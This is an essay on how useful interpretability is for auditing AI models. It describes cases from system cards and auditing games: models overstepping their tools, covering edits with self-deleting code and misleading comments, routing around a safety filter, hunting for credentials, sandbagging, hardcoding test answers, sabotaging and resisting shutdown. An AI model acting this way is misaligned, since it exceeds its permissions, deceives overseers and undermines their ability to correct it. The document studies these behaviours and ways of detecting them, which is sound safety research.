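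Anthropic tried several more interpretability tools on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two months later, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a much larger investigation, in which Anthropic used SAE features to flag episodes from the model's training. In one, the model had found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given. In another, it had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. A person reading these transcripts could have seen what the model did, so the features mainly helped in deciding which transcripts to read.

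Most of the investigation examined what was happening inside the model during misbehaviour that Anthropic had already found in transcripts. The most worrying cases were cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one, the model used self-deleting code to get round a limit on which files it could edit. A comment in the code explained the deletion as a way to keep later file comparisons tidy. Features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the deletion, and a tool that translates activations into English described the deletion as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This was evidence against the comment's otherwise plausible explanation. But the model had also called its own method "sneaky" in writing, so a reader of the transcript already had grounds for suspicion.

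*Claude Mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), a summary of the system card, reports that these cover-ups occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions. A sample of 2,100 ordinary interactions would therefore have at most about a 2% chance of containing one. Both cases that Anthropic examined came from its own everyday use of the model.

Another case shows how easily an auditor could misread a feature. A safety filter had stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, so the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion fired, although the text mentioned neither. The tool that translates activations into English indicated that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features were tracking the model's evasion of a check and did not show that it thought this was wrong. An auditor who saw only the features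 might have concluded that the model knew it was doing wrong.

Auditors also can't easily judge how dangerous a model is from how active a feature is, because more activity doesn't always mean more danger. In one transcript, the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. When the researchers amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped and refused to continue. When they suppressed the feature, the model also searched less, apparently because the idea no longer came up. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it.

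The best candidates for something that only the internals revealed are thoughts about being tested or graded. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports occasional cases in which the model's activations indicated reasoning about how a grader would score its work, while its written reasoning contained none. In some of these cases, the model tried to obscure what it had done. If these readings of the activations are right, they are an example of what the auditing argument predicts, though they rest on the same kind of inference as the filter case.

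Later system cards follow a similar pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated it was aware of overstepping. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places its white-box analysis under the reliability of the alignment assessment. The most serious incidents in its summary were found in other ways. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use caught the model working around safety filters, and an outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have been able to reach.

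By November, Anthropic was scoring test awareness across whole audits. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the activations connected the awareness to something the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate a reader can't tell how far to discount the model's good results. The Sonnet 4.5 card had attempted one a year earlier.

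### Planted and natural flaws

None of these findings from real models resembles the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview. The model's failures mostly came from pushing through obstacles to finish a task someone had given it.

Planted flaws are still valuable because somebody knows what the flaw is and can tell when an audit has missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose a flaw similar to one that occurs naturally. Models exploit weaknesses in the systems that score them, which contributes to their common tendency to flatter users.

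The way researchers plant a flaw may make it unnaturally easy to find. The model in the 2025 game was trained on documents that described its biases, which gave it a concept of them that an SAE could pick up. A model that developed the same behaviour through ordinary training might have no such concept, and its training data might contain nothing that explained the behaviour. There is a similar doubt about the saboteurs. One wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such confessions may occur only because of how they trained the models. Their result still holds, because Bowman found acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs as well as confessions.

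Planting a flaw can also make it unnaturally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to withstand questioning, a protection that many natural flaws lack. The two indirect methods of questioning had some success on the original model and almost none on the Llama version, although both models had the same planted objective. The details of the training may therefore affect an auditor's chances as much as the flaw itself. A success rate from one game is weak evidence of how auditors would do on another model, and weaker evidence of whether they would find a flaw that nobody planted.

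Training data was useful for natural flaws too. When Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour in Mythos Preview had increased late in training, it struggled to trace the change to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better and found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. Similarly, the team that failed in the 2025 game was the one without training data.

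The most direct test on natural behaviour also went against the interpretability tools. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour nobody had planted, then edits the prompt to see which details caused it. They asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The test covers explaining behaviour that is already visible, so a tool could fail it and still be good at finding a hidden objective. But white-box audits of real models have so far mostly explained visible behaviour too.

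## Whether interpretability beats simpler methods, and whether it will be ready in time

An interpretability tool that finds a real problem may still add little if a simpler method would have found it too. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on black-box access, has made this criticism since 2023. He set it out in a series of blog posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, and discussed the series in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023).

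### Casper's standard

Casper wants engineers to judge interpretability tools on the same useful tasks as other methods for testing or debugging models, and to compare them with the best of those methods. He gives a method no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. He accepts three kinds of evidence that someone understands a model: they can predict how it will handle unusual inputs, edit it to change what it does, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job.

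Casper thought most mechanistic work failed this test. Researchers presented hand-picked examples and studied toy problems that a person could solve with a short program. Experts also worked out each explanation by hand, which doesn't scale to large models. Casper says the hard part is coming up with a good hypothesis about what a network is doing, and that toy problems let researchers skip this step, which an auditor of a large model would have to do. He and his colleagues built a benchmark closer to an auditor's situation. It tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden responses to a trigger that somebody has planted in a network.

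In 2024 he sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification: researchers assert an interpretation without testing it.
2. Basic science: the interpretation leads to a prediction, usually a simple one, that turns out to be right.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: the tool does a useful kind of task, but under convenient or hand-picked conditions.
4. Useful engineering: the tool does a useful task better than other techniques.
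5. Net safety benefit: the tool reduces risk more than it helps companies build more capable AI.

At the time, he thought the research had barely begun to produce useful engineering. His example was a project that extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. He knew of no work that had shown a net safety benefit.

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared later that month. By his count, it achieved the three results he had thought more likely than not and none of the seven he had thought unlikely. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each result it achieved and −p for each it didn't, where p was his probability. The total was −0.74, meaning the paper achieved fewer results than his probabilities implied.

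This score is the number of results achieved minus the sum of the probabilities, so Casper had expected about 3.74 results and got 3. The shortfall is small and depends on his expectations as much as on the paper. His more serious complaint was that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could, or compared SAE-based editing with existing ways of changing a model. He began to wonder whether the research was "safety washing". Some readers replied that it was important to learn whether SAEs worked on a large model at all, and that only a company like Anthropic could run the experiment.

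Casper denies that mechanistic interpretability is uniquely useful for fixing deceptive models, but elsewhere calls it "uniquely equipped" to deal with deception, together with mechanistic adversarial examples, which are attacks aimed at a model's internals. These seemingly contradictory claims are compatible if the advantage comes from working on the internals, whether or not anyone understands them. Casper compares a deceptive model to one with a Trojan, because in both cases developers are unlikely to find the trigger by testing and the bad behaviour probably relies on a lot of circuitry. Developers can attack that circuitry without understanding it, for example through latent adversarial training, in which they disturb a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway.

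### SAEs against a simple probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the kind of comparison Casper had asked for. They tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the detector's training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less affected by accidental patterns.

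They trained detectors on the activations of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, using about 4,000 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts hid a harmful request inside a new kind of jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Others contained harmful-looking text but asked for something harmless, such as repeating it in capital letters.

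A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, scored an almost perfect 0.999 on the new prompts. A detector that used only the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team also trained linear probes on activations that an SAE had rebuilt, and these scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the information that marks a request as harmful.

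SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such giveaways before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simple methods without SAEs to find similar flaws in datasets.

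After these results and similar ones elsewhere, DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority. The results count against SAEs more than against looking inside a model, since a linear probe also reads the model's activations. But the probe needed thousands of labelled examples, which don't exist for problems nobody has thought of, and finding such problems was one of the main reasons for building SAEs.

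### What each tool adds to an audit

*AuditBench* compares tools by how much each one helps an automated investigator. Its main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Further training taught the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

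With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, all three methods did about as well as chat alone.

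The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Against the stronger training, the investigator did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

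The black-box tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on these models. This is discouraging for interpretability, because its advocates most hope to catch models that hide their behaviour well.

Some of these failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheated on impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, and the SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator then asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same features.

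Success with white-box tools can also be misleading if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by varying how truthfully their models explained themselves. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to break a safety policy given the level of oversight, the estimated risk and eight other facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some had no training in explaining it, and some confidently described a false one. An AI system saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others, with or without the output of one tool.

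When the models were truthful, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box method. When the explanation was missing or false, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved that a tool can improve the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

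Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. The quantity I, called conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If that person can infer the model's decision rule from the explanation, I is close to zero and no tool can add much.

The case for white-box tools is therefore strongest when a model won't describe its own flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting a correlation of 0.79 between how often models described their planted bias and how well black-box audits did.

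Zhong and colleagues found that most white-box readings mainly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not those facts affected the decision. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant detail of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But for the tool that describes activations in English, the output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the real causes. Without that link, the output is mostly a list of concepts in the transcript, which adds little for an auditor who has already read it.

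### Catching what other methods miss

A tool that does badly on average may still be worth having if it finds flaws that other methods miss. Suppose ordinary testing finds 60 of 100 flawed models. A tool that finds 50 of those 60 adds nothing, but one that finds only 10, all of which testing missed, raises the total to 70.

*AuditBench* found that giving the investigator transcripts from Petri, a black-box tool that runs automated test conversations, lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. But the transcripts also raised the number of times it recognised models that defer to users' mistakes, from 17 to 41 out of 64.

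The benchmark's best example for SAEs is less convincing. One model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with an SAE, and 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped to find it, but the investigator found it with a black-box tool in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

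A game about sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test, provides better evidence that interpretability makes a distinct contribution. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave one team five models and asked which were sandbagging. One of the two that were, called Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model unless its prompt began with a password. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, and changing the prompts didn't reveal its abilities either.

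Probes for deception gave high readings across many of Cedar's tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the auditors didn't trust the probes. They called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed", suspected all three innocent models, and classified just one of the five models correctly.

They had reasons for their distrust. The opposing team had trained one innocent model and one sandbagger to overuse double negatives, which set off the probes. On Oak, the other sandbagger, the probes read no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the game, says that probes and SAEs were useful but fragile, "leading to false negatives". The full paper emphasizes false alarms more. Its evidence for SAEs is also weaker, because the researchers tried them only after learning which models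 were sandbagging. The SAEs found some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether auditors who didn't know the answer could have avoided accusing innocent models.

Training worked better than reading activations. In the second stage, the auditors could train each model on a correct answer to one of the test questions. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which helped them identify it. They still got only two of the five models right, partly because an innocent model also improved and they ran out of time. This training requires access to a model's weights but no understanding of what they do, so the game is stronger evidence for the value of white-box access than for that of interpretability.

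Interpretability succeeded more clearly on the hidden objective from Anthropic's March 2025 game. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents found the cause of the model's behaviour more often with its tool for describing activations in English than without it. Neither the agents nor the tool had seen the training data that caused the problem, which answers one of the main doubts about the original result.

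However, such tools may be unusually good at finding planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training often leaves a concept active that is unrelated to the prompt. If a researcher has trained a model to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. The natural behaviours Karvonen and colleagues studied were usually caused by something in the prompt itself, so no concept looked out of place.

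They also revisited four published cases in which the English-description tool had suggested why a model behaved as it did. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool might still have helped to pick out the right guess, but in the main experiment such tools didn't help agents judge which explanations were correct. That experiment only allowed agents to read activations, so it doesn't test steering, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

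### The 2027 goal and Nanda's middle position

Optimism about SAEs was high in May 2024, when Anthropic had just applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet. Olah told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

In April 2025, Amodei was willing to bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027.

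Anthropic looks unlikely to meet the 2027 goal. Its audits before release and the reading of individual neurons have both made real progress since Amodei wrote. But the goal is for the tools to detect a certain share of problems, and nobody knows that share for natural flaws because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems. Researchers can measure it for planted flaws, but the results are too uneven to call reliable. Amodei's longer forecast could still prove right.

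Neel Nanda no longer expects interpretability to be highly reliable, but he still recommends it as one layer of defence among several. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that any current line of research, whether or not it uses systems' internals, will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. In an interview with Rob Wiblin that July, he said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". He changed his view partly because of time. In Wiblin's summary, the obstacles to deep understanding are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI that matches or exceeds people.

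Nanda's team at DeepMind has accordingly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards tasks on which researchers can measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this change and recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. In December 2025, Nanda supported this approach by citing the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where simple steering had worked better than more complex techniques.

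The team had already followed this advice when it investigated a model that interfered with its own shutdown while working on maths problems. They read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about whether it should finish the problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

Wiblin objected to Nanda that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda's answer is to combine safeguards so that each covers some of the others' gaps. This requires much less of interpretability than serving as an MRI would, but it still depends on interpretability failing on different models from the other checks. Cedar is encouraging because the probes responded to a model that had passed every behavioural check, but it is one planted example, and the auditors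 disregarded the probes.
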